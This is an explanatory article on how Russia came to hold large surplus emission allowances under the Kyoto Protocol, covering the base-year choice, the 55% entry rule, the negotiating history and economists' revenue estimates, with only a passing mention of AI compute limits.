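# Surplus emission allowances and Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, with lessons for limits on AI compute

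## Kyoto's emission targets and why the treaty needed Russia

The Kyoto Protocol is the treaty in which industrialised states first accepted binding numerical limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. It supplemented the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which had only committed those states to aim to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. The new limits covered 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period. A state that stayed under its limit could sell the unused part to a state that went over. Developing countries took on no limits.

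Russia's limit under the Kyoto Protocol equalled its 1990 emissions, but its economy had shrunk drastically after 1990 and its emissions had fallen too, so it stood to receive billions of tonnes of allowances it would not need. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified only in 2004. The spare allowances may have helped persuade Russia to ratify, along with other considerations. An international limit on AI compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) would also have to assign quantities to states, and past use is an obvious basis for assigning them.

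### How the limits worked

Annex I of the 1992 convention names the industrialised states, including those moving from central planning to a market economy. Annex B of the Protocol gives nearly all of them an emission target, expressed as a percentage of base-year emissions. The treaty text in the booklet *The Kyoto Protocol* lists 92% for the members of the European Community and for eight states of central and eastern Europe, 94% for Japan and Canada, 100% for Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand, 108% for Australia and 110% for Iceland. Countries negotiated all of these targets, including Russia's.

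The percentage applies to a state's emissions in its base year, which is 1990 for most parties. Article 3 of the treaty, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998), allowed two exceptions. States in transition to a market economy could use another year or period, and any state could use 1995 for three groups of fluorinated industrial gases. The count includes carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and these fluorinated gases, all converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It excludes most of what forests and land absorb or release.

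A state's total allowance for the period is its assigned amount:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing by a carbon-market analysis firm, illustrates the rule with a hypothetical country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and took a target of 90% of that level. The country may emit an average of 90,000 tonnes a year, so it receives 450,000 allowances for the five years. Each allowance, called an assigned amount unit (AAU), covers one tonne. The limit applies to the five-year total, so the country can make up for high emissions in one year with lower emissions in a later one.

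Economists call this way of allocating allowances grandfathering, because recipients get them free, in proportion to their past emissions. The Annex B percentages vary that proportion only narrowly, from 92 to 110 percent. A state's base-year emissions therefore affect its assigned amount far more than its negotiated target does.

### Russia's assigned amount

Each state with a target had to report its base-year emissions and calculate its own assigned amount, and a team of foreign experts then checked the work. Russia sent its report on 20 February 2007, some weeks late, and six reviewers spent a week in Moscow that July. The result is in UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of the Russian Federation* (2008):

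3,323,419,064 tonnes × 100% × 5 = 16.617 billion tonnes

The official figure is 16,617,095,319 tonnes, one tonne below the product because of rounding.

Russia's original base-year estimate was lower, at about 3.216 billion tonnes, which gave an assigned amount of 16.082 billion. After the reviewers raised problems with the inventory, Russia recalculated its emissions from most kinds of energy use, from cement, lime, steel and aluminium, and from wastewater. The estimate for 1990 rose by 107 million tonnes, while the estimate for 2004, the latest year under review, fell by 26 million. According to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, the higher base year gave Russia 535 million extra tonnes over the five years, about as much as France emits in one. Before the recalculation, many tables had used an even lower figure for 1990, 2.99 billion tonnes, which a UN table still listed in November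 2007.

A spokesman for the UN climate secretariat told Reuters that the expert team had scrutinised the changes closely, and nothing in the review suggests that Russia inflated the numbers. But the reviewers found considerable gaps in the inventory, and Russia had estimated the uncertainty of its figures only for agriculture and land use. Emissions for a past base year are an estimate that each state makes from its own records. Russia's final estimate came more than three years after ratification, so the governments that bargained over Russian entry did not know exactly how many allowances were at stake.

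By 2004 Russian emissions were 2.126 billion tonnes, 36.0% below the base year. If they had stayed at that level through 2008–2012, Russia would have used 10.63 billion tonnes of its assigned amount and had 5.99 billion left over. Allowances beyond what a state would emit without any climate policy are called surplus allowances. According to Reuters, Russia had units to sell mainly because inefficient Soviet industries had collapsed, and the government had made no special effort to cut emissions.

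The review's figures show that most of the surplus came from the choice of base year. With the 92% target of the European states, Russia would have received 1.3 billion tonnes less, and most of the surplus would have remained. With 1995 as the base year and a target of 100%, it would have received about 11.0 billion tonnes, or 5.6 billion less, and the surplus would nearly have vanished. This comparison is rough because the 1995 energy estimate did not go through the same revision. To get the same result by changing only the percentage, the negotiators would have had to set Russia's target at about 64%, when no other country's was below 92%.

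### Trading and carry-over

A surplus has value only if its owner can sell it or keep it, and the Protocol allowed both. Under Article 17, states with Annex B targets may trade allowances with one another. A sale lowers the seller's assigned amount and raises the buyer's by the same quantity, so the total stays the same. The article also requires trading to be "supplemental to domestic actions", but sets no numerical limit on how much a state may buy.

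To take part, a state needed a working system for estimating emissions, a registry to hold its units, and annual inventories that passed review. It also had to keep a minimum number of units, called the commitment period reserve, so that it did not sell units it would later need. According to Point Carbon, the reserve was 90% of the assigned amount or five times the emissions in the latest reviewed inventory, whichever was lower. For Russia, the second figure was much lower, at 10.63 billion tonnes. The reserve therefore left Russia free to sell the entire difference between its assigned amount and its current emissions.

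Critics call surplus allowances "hot air". Suppose a state is on course to exceed its limit by 10 million tonnes. It can cut its own emissions by that much, or buy units from a state that has freed them by cutting its emissions, and either way 10 million tonnes stay out of the atmosphere. If it buys surplus units instead, nobody emits less, because the buyer makes no cuts and the seller was never going to use the units. The sale does not break the collective limit, since the surplus was already inside it. The critics are really objecting to how loosely the negotiators set that limit. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, legal researchers at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, add in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* that Russians probably saw the surplus differently. It was the by-product of a humiliating economic decline, and money from selling it would have looked more like compensation than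 a windfall.

Russia could also save its surplus for later. Under Article 3.13, a state that emits less than its assigned amount may ask to have the difference added to its assigned amount for later commitment periods. The limits for those periods were left to future amendments of Annex B, and no amendment could change a state's entry without its written consent. Russia could therefore refuse any later target that might use up its surplus.

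Under Joint Implementation (Article 6), a project that cuts emissions in one state, such as repairing a Russian district heating network, can earn credits that another state counts towards its own target.

### The 55 per cent rule

None of this would bind anyone until enough states had ratified the Protocol. Under Article 25 (UNFCCC), it would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I states that together accounted for at least 55% of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

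The drafters fixed each state's weight in advance, in a table at the end of the conference report. The table covers the 34 Annex I states that had submitted their first national reports by the day of adoption. Their carbon dioxide emissions, excluding land use, total 13.73 billion tonnes, of which the United States accounts for 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. Russia later revised its base-year emissions upward, which increased its allowances but not its weight, because Article 25 uses the figures as they stood in December 1997.

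At first the rule gave Russia no special power, because the other Annex I states would have reached 82.6% without it if they had all ratified. That changed in March 2001, when the George W. Bush administration announced that it would not ratify the treaty, which the Clinton administration had signed in November 1998. This is usually called a withdrawal, although the United States had never become a party. The announcement also took the largest likely buyer of allowances out of the market.

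American emissions still counted toward the total after the United States pulled out. The remaining states held 63.9% and needed to reach 55%, so states with 86% of the remaining emissions had to ratify. The table adds up 1990 figures to show the share the other Annex I states could reach, depending on which states stayed out.

| States that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions held by the rest | Enough for entry into force? |
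|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | yes |
| United States | 63.9% | yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% | no |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | no |
| United States and the 15 EU members | 39.7% | no |

A state is pivotal if an agreement cannot take effect without it. With the United States out, Russia was the only single state that was pivotal whatever the others did. The EU's 15 members were pivotal as a bloc, and Japan was pivotal if Australia stayed out, as it did until December 2007. But the EU and its members ratified on 31 May 2002 and Japan followed on 4 June, and a state that has ratified can no longer delay entry into force. Iceland had become the 55th party that May, which met the first condition. Canada and Poland ratified in December. From then on, Russia was the one state whose ratification would decide whether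 the treaty took effect, because of its share of emissions and because it had not yet ratified. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya also conclude that crossing the threshold depended on Russia once the United States had decided against ratification.

Russia's large emissions in 1990 thus gave it both a surplus to sell and the deciding share of the emissions counted toward the 55% threshold. Ukraine had the same 100% target and also had a large surplus, but it was left out of the 1997 table because its first national report had not arrived in time. Its ratification in April 2004 therefore added nothing to the 55%.

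Russia signed the Protocol on 11 March 1999, four days before the period for signature closed. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved ratification by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October 2004, a few months after Russia and the EU agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin approved it on 4 November. Russia notified the United Nations on 18 November, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

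## How negotiators gave Russia a target above its emissions

Governments took 1990 as the base year because the 1992 convention already used it, and each wrote in its own percentage on the last night in Kyoto. Nothing in the negotiating record suggests that anyone meant to give Russia billions of spare allowances, although governments knowingly let states sell allowances they did not need. The European Union had warned months earlier that this would let Russia and its neighbours sell allowances without cutting emissions, but the United States refused to sign a treaty without trading.

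*Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), written for the UN climate secretariat, is a detailed article-by-article history of the drafting. Joanna Depledge followed the talks in person, and their chairman, the Argentine ambassador Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, reviewed her text. She covers proposals and drafts closely but writes much less about what governments agreed in private.

### The base year and Russia's demands

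Most proposals used 1990 as the base year, including those of the EU, the United States, Japan, the small island states and the developing countries as a group. Canada, Iceland and Norway wanted the option of an average over several years, and delegates considered 1988 to 1992. They dropped the idea partly because emission data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan later tried to add 1995 as an alternative. Estrada was reluctant because the base year was one of the few points delegates had agreed on early, and he feared a new dispute. A 1995 base year would have removed nearly all of Russia's surplus, but Depledge does not connect Japan's attempt with Russia.

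Russia at first opposed any numerical limits, according to the political scientist Liliana Andonova. In February 1997 it proposed that one group of industrialised states, apparently the transition economies, need only hold their emissions at the 1990 level by 2010, while the others made further cuts. It also wanted transition economies to be allowed to stay at the 1990 level until their GDP per head caught up with the average of the other industrialised states.

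Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, a study of why Russia ratified, say that Russia and Ukraine insisted on the 1990 level although their emissions had dropped substantially when Soviet-era industry collapsed. The size of the drop was publicly known. The World Energy Council put the emissions of Russia and of central and eastern Europe at 31% below 1990, according to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety* (1997), a report from the conference. By that estimate, a limit at the 1990 level was about 45% above the region's emissions.

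### How Russia got from minus 5 to zero

Delegates had argued since 1995 about whether all industrialised states should make the same percentage cut. Several governments that wanted different targets proposed formulas for setting them. Norway and Iceland, for example, wanted tougher targets for states with high emissions per unit of GDP, high emissions per head or high incomes. Under their formula, Russia's wasteful industry would have made its target tougher, while its low incomes would have made it easier. No formula won enough support, and by the summer of 1997 Estrada had concluded that states would have to negotiate their own targets.

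On 8 December Estrada gave governments until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him numbers. None arrived officially, so he drew up his own list from earlier pledges and what he had heard of negotiating positions. He gave the EU and the eastern European states applying to join it a cut of 8%. Russia and Ukraine got a cut of 5%, the same as the United States and Canada. He circulated the list that evening, and within two hours delegations and their ministers were coming to see him about whether they could accept it.

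His next draft left the column of targets blank. Near the end of the final session, on 11 December, delegates walked up to the podium with their numbers and the secretariat filled them in. The conference adopted the list without debate, except that Iceland called its own target unattainable and Luxembourg asked for a footnote. Nine parties out of 41 ended up with a different figure from the one Estrada had proposed:

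| State | Estrada's list, 9 December | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −5% | 0% |
| Ukraine | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Hungary | −8% | −6% |
| Poland | −8% | −6% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |

Depledge does not explain why Russia changed its number or say whether another government had agreed to it beforehand, but the procedure did not require anyone's agreement. Australia, Hungary and Poland also ended up with weaker targets, so Russia was not getting special treatment. Other governments noticed the effect on the total. Estrada had raised the collective target to 6%, hoping for a bigger American cut, and had to bring it back to 5% once Russia and Ukraine had settled on zero.

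With the base year that reviewers later approved, those five percentage points gave Russia 831 million tonnes of extra allowances over the commitment period, only about a seventh of the surplus. The small island states had asked for the deepest early cut, 20% for every industrialised state. If that cut had applied to 2008–2012 and Russia's emissions had stayed at their 2004 level, Russia would still have had about 2.7 billion tonnes to spare.

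### What the flexibility clause allowed

Russia gained much less from the treaty's special provisions for transition economies. Article 3.5 let some of them use an earlier base year. Article 3.6 gave them "a certain degree of flexibility" in carrying out their commitments, but not in meeting the emission limits. Poland and others had asked for this flexibility with matters such as submitting national reports in mind. The United States had already objected that too much leeway would make the level of these states' targets uncertain.

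Delegates provisionally agreed on both paragraphs on the evening of 3 December, before any other part of the treaty. When the text came up again, Russia proposed deleting the words that excluded the emission limits. This would have given it room to miss its target, in addition to a target far above its emissions. Estrada refused to reopen the matter. Henry and Sundstrom cite Article 3.6 when they write that Russia wanted flexibility in meeting emission targets. Depledge shows that Russia wanted this but did not get it.

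### The fight over trading

In July 1996 the United States announced that it would support binding targets together with emissions trading, which would lower the cost of meeting them. A country where cutting emissions is expensive can pay another to make cheaper cuts, and both can gain. *The Kyoto Protocol*, an October 2000 working paper by the economist Sergey Paltsev, reported that in most models the United States, Canada and Japan would need to cut emissions to 25–35% below their expected 2010 levels. The EU and its eastern associates expected to need a reduction of only about 8%, and were more confident of managing it at home.

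The EU first raised the problem of surplus allowances at the talks in Bonn in the summer of 1997. Its delegates said that if states could buy past reductions from transition economies, they could meet their targets without any further cuts. They proposed a ban on trading based on emission levels reached before trading began. They also wanted domestic action to be the "main means" of meeting targets. Estrada put the ban into his October draft, and by November it was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On 9 December he deleted it, along with the words "main means", and kept only the milder requirement that trading be "supplemental". The same draft contained his 5% cut for Russia, which would have done far less than the ban to keep surplus allowances off the market.

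The United States and Russia had meanwhile found a common interest. On the eve of the conference, Russia proposed a "universal bubble". Depledge and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) describe a plan in which each industrialised state would keep its own commitment and the sum would become a collective limit. The India Environment Portal report describes a version that would have been worth more to buyers, in which industrialised states outside the EU could use Russia's low emissions to cover their own increases. It adds that American delegates were enthusiastic, and that by 9 December the United States and its allies had apparently reached an understanding with Russia. There was a rumour that the Americans would buy 800 million tonnes of credits. Neither Depledge nor the Bulletin's account of the opening days confirms such a deal.

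Developing countries came closest to stopping emissions trading. The final session reached the subject at about 3:30 a.m., and delegates made some 50 interventions, many of them opposed to the text. India and China led the objections. The American delegate replied that his government would sign only if the treaty allowed trading, according to India Environment Portal. Estrada warned that the issue could "blow up" the protocol and called a break. He returned with a short separate article that allowed trading in principle and left the rules to later conferences.

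In 1999 the EU used that opening to propose numerical ceilings. According to Paltsev, a state could sell no more than 5% of the average of its assigned amount and five times its base-year emissions. Russia's target was 100% of its base-year emissions, so the two quantities were equal and it could have sold about 831 million tonnes, or 14% of its surplus. A buyer could acquire up to 5% by the same formula, or up to half the difference between its assigned amount and five times its actual emissions in any year from 1994 to 2002. A state could raise either ceiling by proving that it had made larger cuts through its own measures since 1993. Russia would have struggled to do so, because its emissions had fallen mainly through economic decline.

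Economists disagreed about what these rules meant. Researchers at the International Energy Agency calculated that buyers would be short by 819.5 million tonnes of carbon in 2010 and could buy at most 297.5 million under the ceilings, while transition economies could sell only 52 million. Another group concluded that the proposal banned sales of surplus allowances but set no limit on sales of genuine reductions. Paltsev's own analysis explains that a limit on buyers would not have been enough, because surplus allowances cost nothing to produce. If demand shrinks and the price falls, sellers who would have to pay for real cuts drop out first, and sales of surplus allowances fall only once demand is smaller than the surplus. A limit on sellers restricts sales of the surplus, but it also raises the price, so Russia might have earned more by selling less, and it could have banked the rest for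 a later period.

Paltsev thought that Russia could not credibly threaten to leave over the ceilings unless it acted together with other opponents, such as the United States and Japan. The United States abandoned the treaty five months after his paper, which made a possible Russian refusal far more dangerous. At Bonn in July 2001, the EU gave up numerical ceilings, and governments agreed only that domestic action should be a significant part of each state's effort. The remaining restriction on sales, the commitment period reserve, still let Russia sell its whole surplus.

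### Was the surplus an inducement?

According to Andonova, Kyoto gave Russia a significant economic stake in joining the climate regime. The political scientist Theresa Sabonis-Helf adds in *Climate Change Policy in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan* that developed countries encouraged all three states to enter the negotiations, and that the states stood to benefit from the treaty's trading and project schemes. Both accounts are consistent with a deliberate payment to Russia, but an incentive can exist without anyone having intended it.

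Other governments also had less reason to offer Russia concessions in 1997 than they would later. Russia could not yet block the treaty alone, and Estrada had chosen the 55% threshold partly to limit the power of any one or two states to do so. The United States more likely took its position because it needed cheap allowances and Russia would have them. Most of the surplus was an accidental result of the base year. American pressure for trading then made the surplus valuable, and Russia had good reason to defend it.

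### The forest credits of 2001

The larger forest credit that Russia won at Marrakesh in November 2001 looks much more like a deliberate concession. At Kyoto, states had agreed to count the planting and clearing of forests since 1990, but not the growth of managed forests. They postponed the decision on other activities, but a late Japanese amendment, supported by the EU and the United States, allowed states to count any that were later approved in the first commitment period. In Bonn in July 2001, governments accepted forest management, with a ceiling for each state. Russia's was 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia objected, and at Marrakesh the other governments raised it to 33 million.

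One tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the increase let Russia claim up to 56 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 282 million over the commitment period. That is less than 5% of the surplus Russia already had, and Russia did not need forest credits to meet its target. But while every state had chosen its own percentage in 1997, in 2001 the other governments changed an agreed figure for Russia alone, when they needed its ratification. Even after this concession, Russia took another three years to ratify.

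### Windfall or compensation

Transition economies disputed that they had received anything extra. Batruch (1998), in *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries?*, a legal article on fairness in the climate treaties, reports that these countries thought it natural to have the same base year as everyone else and expected their economies to recover. A fast enough recovery would have left no surplus to sell by 2008, and in 1998 nobody could rule that out.

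The climate convention also gave some grounds for lenient treatment. Under it, transition economies were expected to stabilise their emissions as richer states were, but they did not have to finance developing countries and could receive technology from abroad. Batruch bases the justification for the surplus on this principle of treating states differently according to their economic prospects. The EU followed a similar principle among its own members. When it proposed a collective cut of 15% in March 1997, it planned to let Portugal increase its emissions by up to 40% while other members made deeper cuts.

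Critics replied that Russia had done nothing to earn the allowances. One campaigner at Kyoto asked what good it would do the environment if the United States took advantage of Russia's economic collapse. Russia's case is also weaker because Poland and Hungary had gone through a similar transition and accepted targets 6% below their base periods.

The need for room to grow is a good argument for a generous limit, but it does not justify selling the unused part. If Russia had kept its 100% target and the EU's 1997 ban on trading past reductions had survived, Russia could have returned to its 1990 emissions without penalty but earned nothing from its economic collapse. Anyone who defends the sales has to argue that Russia deserved money for the collapse itself, which is close to how Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think many Russians saw it. But selling allowances is a poor way to compensate Russia,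 because the buyer gets the right to emit more in return for its money, and the extra emissions harm others, including poor countries that had no allowances to sell.

India objected to the whole arrangement on those grounds. On the last night, its delegates argued that developing countries had no emission rights to trade unless someone gave them a quota, and asked for rules on the "equitable allocation of initial entitlements". Developing countries had earlier resisted terms such as "emissions allowed" because they did not want the treaty to imply that industrialised states had a right to pollute. Batruch worried that if being poorer entitled Russia to a surplus, developing countries could claim one too when they were asked to accept limits in the next round of negotiations. Their emissions were on course to overtake those of the industrialised world by 2020.

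## What economists expected the surplus to be worth

Russia's government had to work out whether its spare allowances made the treaty worth joining, and between 1998 and 2004 economists gave it very different answers. Early estimates of the income ran to billions of dollars a year, in some cases tens of billions. By 2004 one consultancy's low estimate was $150 million, and President Putin's chief economic adviser was claiming that Russia would run out of allowances.

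### When joining pays

Economists usually assume that a government joins a treaty if the country does better inside it than outside. For a climate treaty with tradable allowances, the condition is roughly:

climate benefit + allowance revenue + side payments > abatement cost + lost fuel income

Abatement cost is what the country spends on cutting its own emissions. Lost fuel income matters to exporters such as Russia because states that limit their emissions burn less oil, gas and coal, which lowers both fuel prices and imports. A side payment is a benefit that other governments give a state to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse or delay. It can be money or a concession in another negotiation.

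Each term counts only the difference that joining makes. If a treaty will take effect anyway, a small oil exporter will lose fuel income and benefit from other states' emission cuts whether or not it joins, so neither affects its decision much. Both matter to a pivotal state. From the end of 2002, a Russian refusal would have stopped the treaty, which would have protected Russia's fuel income but lost it whatever it expected to gain from slower warming.

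A pivotal state can also demand a price for joining. Suppose Russia would lose $1 billion a year under the treaty, and the European Union valued having the treaty in force at $3 billion a year. Any payment between those amounts would leave both better off, and bargaining would decide the figure. If Russia instead stood to gain $1 billion a year without a payment, refusing would hurt Russia, and it could get a payment only if the EU believed it might refuse anyway. A valuable surplus therefore gave Russia a reason to join but weakened its case for asking for more. Russia's threat to stay out remained believable as long as nobody knew what the surplus was worth.

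Economists in France, Switzerland and the United States modelled most of this condition shortly before Russia decided. Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues (2003), in *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol*, treated Russia and Ukraine as a single seller that chooses its allowance price and its own emission cuts so as to maximise:

allowance revenue + gain or loss from changed trade prices − abatement cost

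They totaled this over the years to 2040, discounting future years at 5%. The middle term mostly reflects the price of oil and gas. Abatement cost was zero as long as Russia's emissions stayed under its limit. They left out side payments and climate benefits. They also expected environmental reasons to have little influence on Russia's decision, since many Russians thought warming would not be so bad for a cold country. On these assumptions, Russia's decision depended on allowance revenue, fuel income and whatever other governments offered.

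### Six scenarios for the surplus

The best-known estimate of the revenue dates from before the United States left the Protocol. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, started from six energy scenarios that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, developed with the World Energy Council. The scenarios gave emissions for the former Soviet Union as a whole. The researchers assigned 63% of these emissions to Russia and 17% to Ukraine, their 1990 shares, and compared each country's total for 2008–2012 with five times its 1990 level. They counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which made up 79% of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in 1990.

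These estimates use tonnes of carbon, the unit most economists used at the time. The table also gives the figures in tonnes of carbon dioxide, the treaty's unit, at 3.67 tonnes for each tonne of carbon.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Russian surplus, 2008–2012 (million tonnes of carbon) | Same surplus (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | Russian revenue at $50 per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
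| A1 | High growth, plentiful oil and gas | 102 | 0.37 | $5 billion |
| A2 | High growth, heavy use of coal | 9 | 0.03 | $0.5 billion |
| A3 | High growth, shift away from fossil fuels | 367 | 1.35 | $20 billion |
| B | Moderate growth, "middle course" | 877 | 3.22 | $40 billion |
| C1 | Strong climate policy, renewable energy | 532 | 1.95 | price near zero |
| C2 | Strong climate policy, new nuclear reactors | 552 | 2.02 | price near zero |

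Russia had a surplus in all six scenarios, even in A2, where the economy grew fast and burned a lot of coal. The surplus was largest in the middle scenario, because the former Soviet economies stayed weak for longer. Expert reviewers considered that scenario the most likely.

Victor and colleagues then valued the surplus at $20, $50 and $150 per tonne of carbon, in 1990 dollars. The $20 price was close to an estimate by the US Council of Economic Advisers. Critics thought that estimate too low because it assumed cheap emission cuts and an efficient market. Victor and colleagues considered $50 realistic under optimistic assumptions and $150 realistic under pessimistic ones, such as a market that worked badly.

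For the middle scenario at $50, the calculation is:

877 million tonnes of carbon × $50 = $43.9 billion

In the treaty's units, the total is 3,216 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at $13.64 a tonne, or about $43.9 billion. That is about $8.8 billion a year over five years. The published table rounds the total to $40 billion.

Ukraine's surplus in this scenario was 241 million tonnes of carbon. Together the two countries could have earned between $22 billion and $170 billion, or $4–34 billion a year. By comparison, Russia's gas exports brought in $10 billion in 1997. Henry and Sundstrom give almost the same range as the potential income of Russia alone, but that range covers both countries. At the same prices, Russia's share comes to about $3.5–26 billion a year.

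The surplus and the price were linked. In A2, high emissions everywhere would have pushed the price up, perhaps above $150, but left Russia with almost nothing to sell. In the two climate-policy scenarios, Russia had more than 500 million tonnes of carbon to sell, but the industrialised states as a group were already below their targets, so nobody needed to buy. Russia would have earned most if its own economy stayed weak while Western economies grew and kept burning coal.

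Other uncertainties were almost as large. One team of modellers found that counting methane and the other greenhouse gases could shrink the former Soviet surplus by nearly 60%. Victor and colleagues distrusted this result because it relied on American data about the cost of cutting emissions. Estimates for Russia's forests in the early 1990s ranged from a net release of 69 million tonnes of carbon a year to a net absorption of 184 million. Over five years, the gap between these estimates is larger than the largest surplus in the table. In 2001, governments agreed on a ceiling for forest credits, which removed most of this uncertainty.

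The Clean Development Mechanism, which let investors earn credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, could also lower the price. Victor and colleagues thought that if cheap projects were plentiful, they could hold the price to a few dollars per tonne and Russia and Ukraine's total income over the five years to perhaps $10 billion. They also doubted that the money would do Russia much good, since it would probably go into private hands and feed corruption, and some of it would never reach the country.

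Their estimates of the quantity turned out to be low. Official figures for 2004 put Russia on course for a surplus of 5.99 billion tonnes, counting all gases, compared with 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the highest of the six scenarios. Their price estimates were a much bigger problem, because all three assumed that the United States would buy allowances.

### After the United States left

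The same study's figures show how the American withdrawal affected the market. In the middle scenario, Western Europe, North America and the industrialised Pacific states together exceeded their targets by 2,697 million tonnes of carbon over the five years. North America accounted for 1,838 million of that, or 68%. Without it, the remaining buyers were short by 859 million tonnes, while Russia and Ukraine had 1,118 million to sell. This calculation also leaves out Canada, but its shortage was small compared with the American one. Buyers could therefore have covered their whole shortage without cutting any emissions at home, and sellers would still have had allowances left. Since surplus allowances cost nothing to produce, competing sellers would have accepted almost any price.

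Current emissions supported the same conclusion. In *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, an assessment that the Swedish, Canadian and Swiss governments sponsored, Grubb calculated that in 2000 the United States was about 300 million tonnes of carbon over its annual target, the EU 70 million and Canada 40 million. Russia's emissions were 451 million tonnes, against 647 million in 1990, so its surplus alone was far larger than the EU and Canadian shortages combined. The forecasts had also changed for reasons unrelated to the United States. Emissions in most transition economies had not risen with economic growth as modellers had expected, and the forest credits of 2001 reduced the number of allowances buyers needed.

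Grubb compared five studies of the allowance price with and without the United States. In four of them the price fell by between 55% and 84%, for example from $22 to $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide in one and from $52 to $8 in another. In the fifth, the price without the United States was close to zero. The percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because the studies used different emission forecasts and some left out forest credits. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, also found that without the United States the price would drop substantially and the remaining states could meet their joint target.

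Grubb doubted that the market would work as these models assumed. Each allowance carried an identifier showing which country had issued it, so governments could choose whose units to accept, and most had political reasons to avoid the Russian surplus. The EU was likely to buy first from the eastern European states about to join it, whose surplus of more than 80 million tonnes of carbon exceeded what the EU needed. Japan had a territorial dispute with Russia, and none of the 20 joint emission projects that its trade ministry announced in 1998 had gone ahead. Canadian environmental groups objected to paying Russia for doing nothing.

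He expected buyers to insist on a Green Investment Scheme, under which Russia would sell surplus allowances and promise to spend the proceeds on environmental projects. Even then, he thought governments might trade these allowances in bulk at less than £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, while credits from small renewable energy projects in developing countries might sell for up to £25. Buyers' concern for the environment would thus support the price of other credits more than the price of Russia's.

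In 2004 the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates estimated that Russia would likely earn $150 million to $2 billion a year from allowance trading, according to Henry and Sundstrom. Even the top of that range is more than 90% below Russia's part of the estimate in Victor and colleagues' middle scenario. The American withdrawal explains only part of the difference, because the two studies also made different assumptions about buyers and forest credits. But by the time Russia decided, it could reasonably expect hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or a couple of billion if sales went well.

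### Selling less to earn more

Russia could try to raise the price by holding allowances back. Its profit on the surplus was the price times the quantity sold, so if selling 1% less raised the price by more than 1%, Russia would earn more. It would earn the most by cutting sales until a further 1% cut raised the price by only 1%.

Before the American withdrawal, the gain from restricting sales looked small. Victor and colleagues cite a model in which Russia and eastern Europe acted together as a monopoly. This raised the price from $73 to $105 per tonne of carbon (about $20 to $29 per tonne of carbon dioxide), but the sellers' profits rose by only 10% because they sold less.

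Bernard and colleagues made the comparison with two models of the world economy, one from MIT and one French. They calculated Russia's gain from trading allowances up to 2040, assuming that the 2008–2012 targets stayed in place throughout. The French model gives these results, all relative to a treaty without trading:

| Russia's way of selling | Gain with the United States in the treaty | Gain without the United States |
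|---|---|---|
| Sells without restricting supply | $389 billion | $147 billion |
| Withholds allowances to earn most in each period | $406 billion | $239 billion |
| Withholds and saves allowances to earn most over the whole period | $411 billion | $267 billion |

If the United States participates, withholding allowances adds at most $22 billion, or 6%. Without the United States, it adds $120 billion, or 82%. The American withdrawal made the surplus much less valuable but made it far more important for Russia to manage its sales.

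These totals overstate Russia's gain from ratifying because they are measured against a treaty without trading. Under such a treaty, Russia would lose fuel income and get nothing in return, leaving it worse off than with no treaty at all. Some of the $147 billion only makes up for that loss. The totals also depend on targets staying unchanged for three decades, which nobody had agreed to.

Other studies produced more modest figures for the first commitment period. Most of the studies Bernard and colleagues reviewed found that, without the United States, Russia and Ukraine should sell only about half their surplus, at prices of $20 to $57 per tonne of carbon. Grubb describes a model in which the transition economies did best by selling about a fifth of their combined surplus, which would have earned them slightly more than $2 billion a year together. That total is close to the top of the 2004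 range for Russia alone, so the upper estimate seems to require either careful control of sales or unusually willing buyers.

Russia would have needed Ukraine's cooperation to control the price, because Ukraine's surplus was large enough to undercut it. Bernard and colleagues assumed that the two countries would sell together, but admitted that this might be unrealistic. Grubb compared Russia's position to Saudi Arabia's in the oil market. If Ukraine did not cooperate, Russia could end up holding back allowances to support the price while its rivals sold theirs.

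Russia could save withheld allowances for later periods, but Victor and colleagues did not think it would. They compared Russia to a government department that fails to spend its budget and gets a smaller one the next year. The comparison is not quite right, because Russia's limit could not change without its consent, though other governments could still ask for a tighter limit in return for something Russia wanted. Persson and Azar saw saving as the solution to the whole problem. In their model, states cut emissions early and saved allowances if governments agreed on strict later targets soon enough.

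### Oil and gas income

The more allowances Russia withheld, the more its fuel customers would have to cut their use of oil, gas and coal, and the further world fuel prices would fall. Bernard and colleagues therefore expected Russia to weigh the extra allowance revenue against the lost revenue from fuel exports. Henry and Sundstrom cite a projection by the economist Bjart Holtsmark in which a high allowance price comes with lower oil and gas prices. The highest estimates of allowance revenue thus overstate Russia's gain, because its fuel losses would have been greatest when allowance prices were high.

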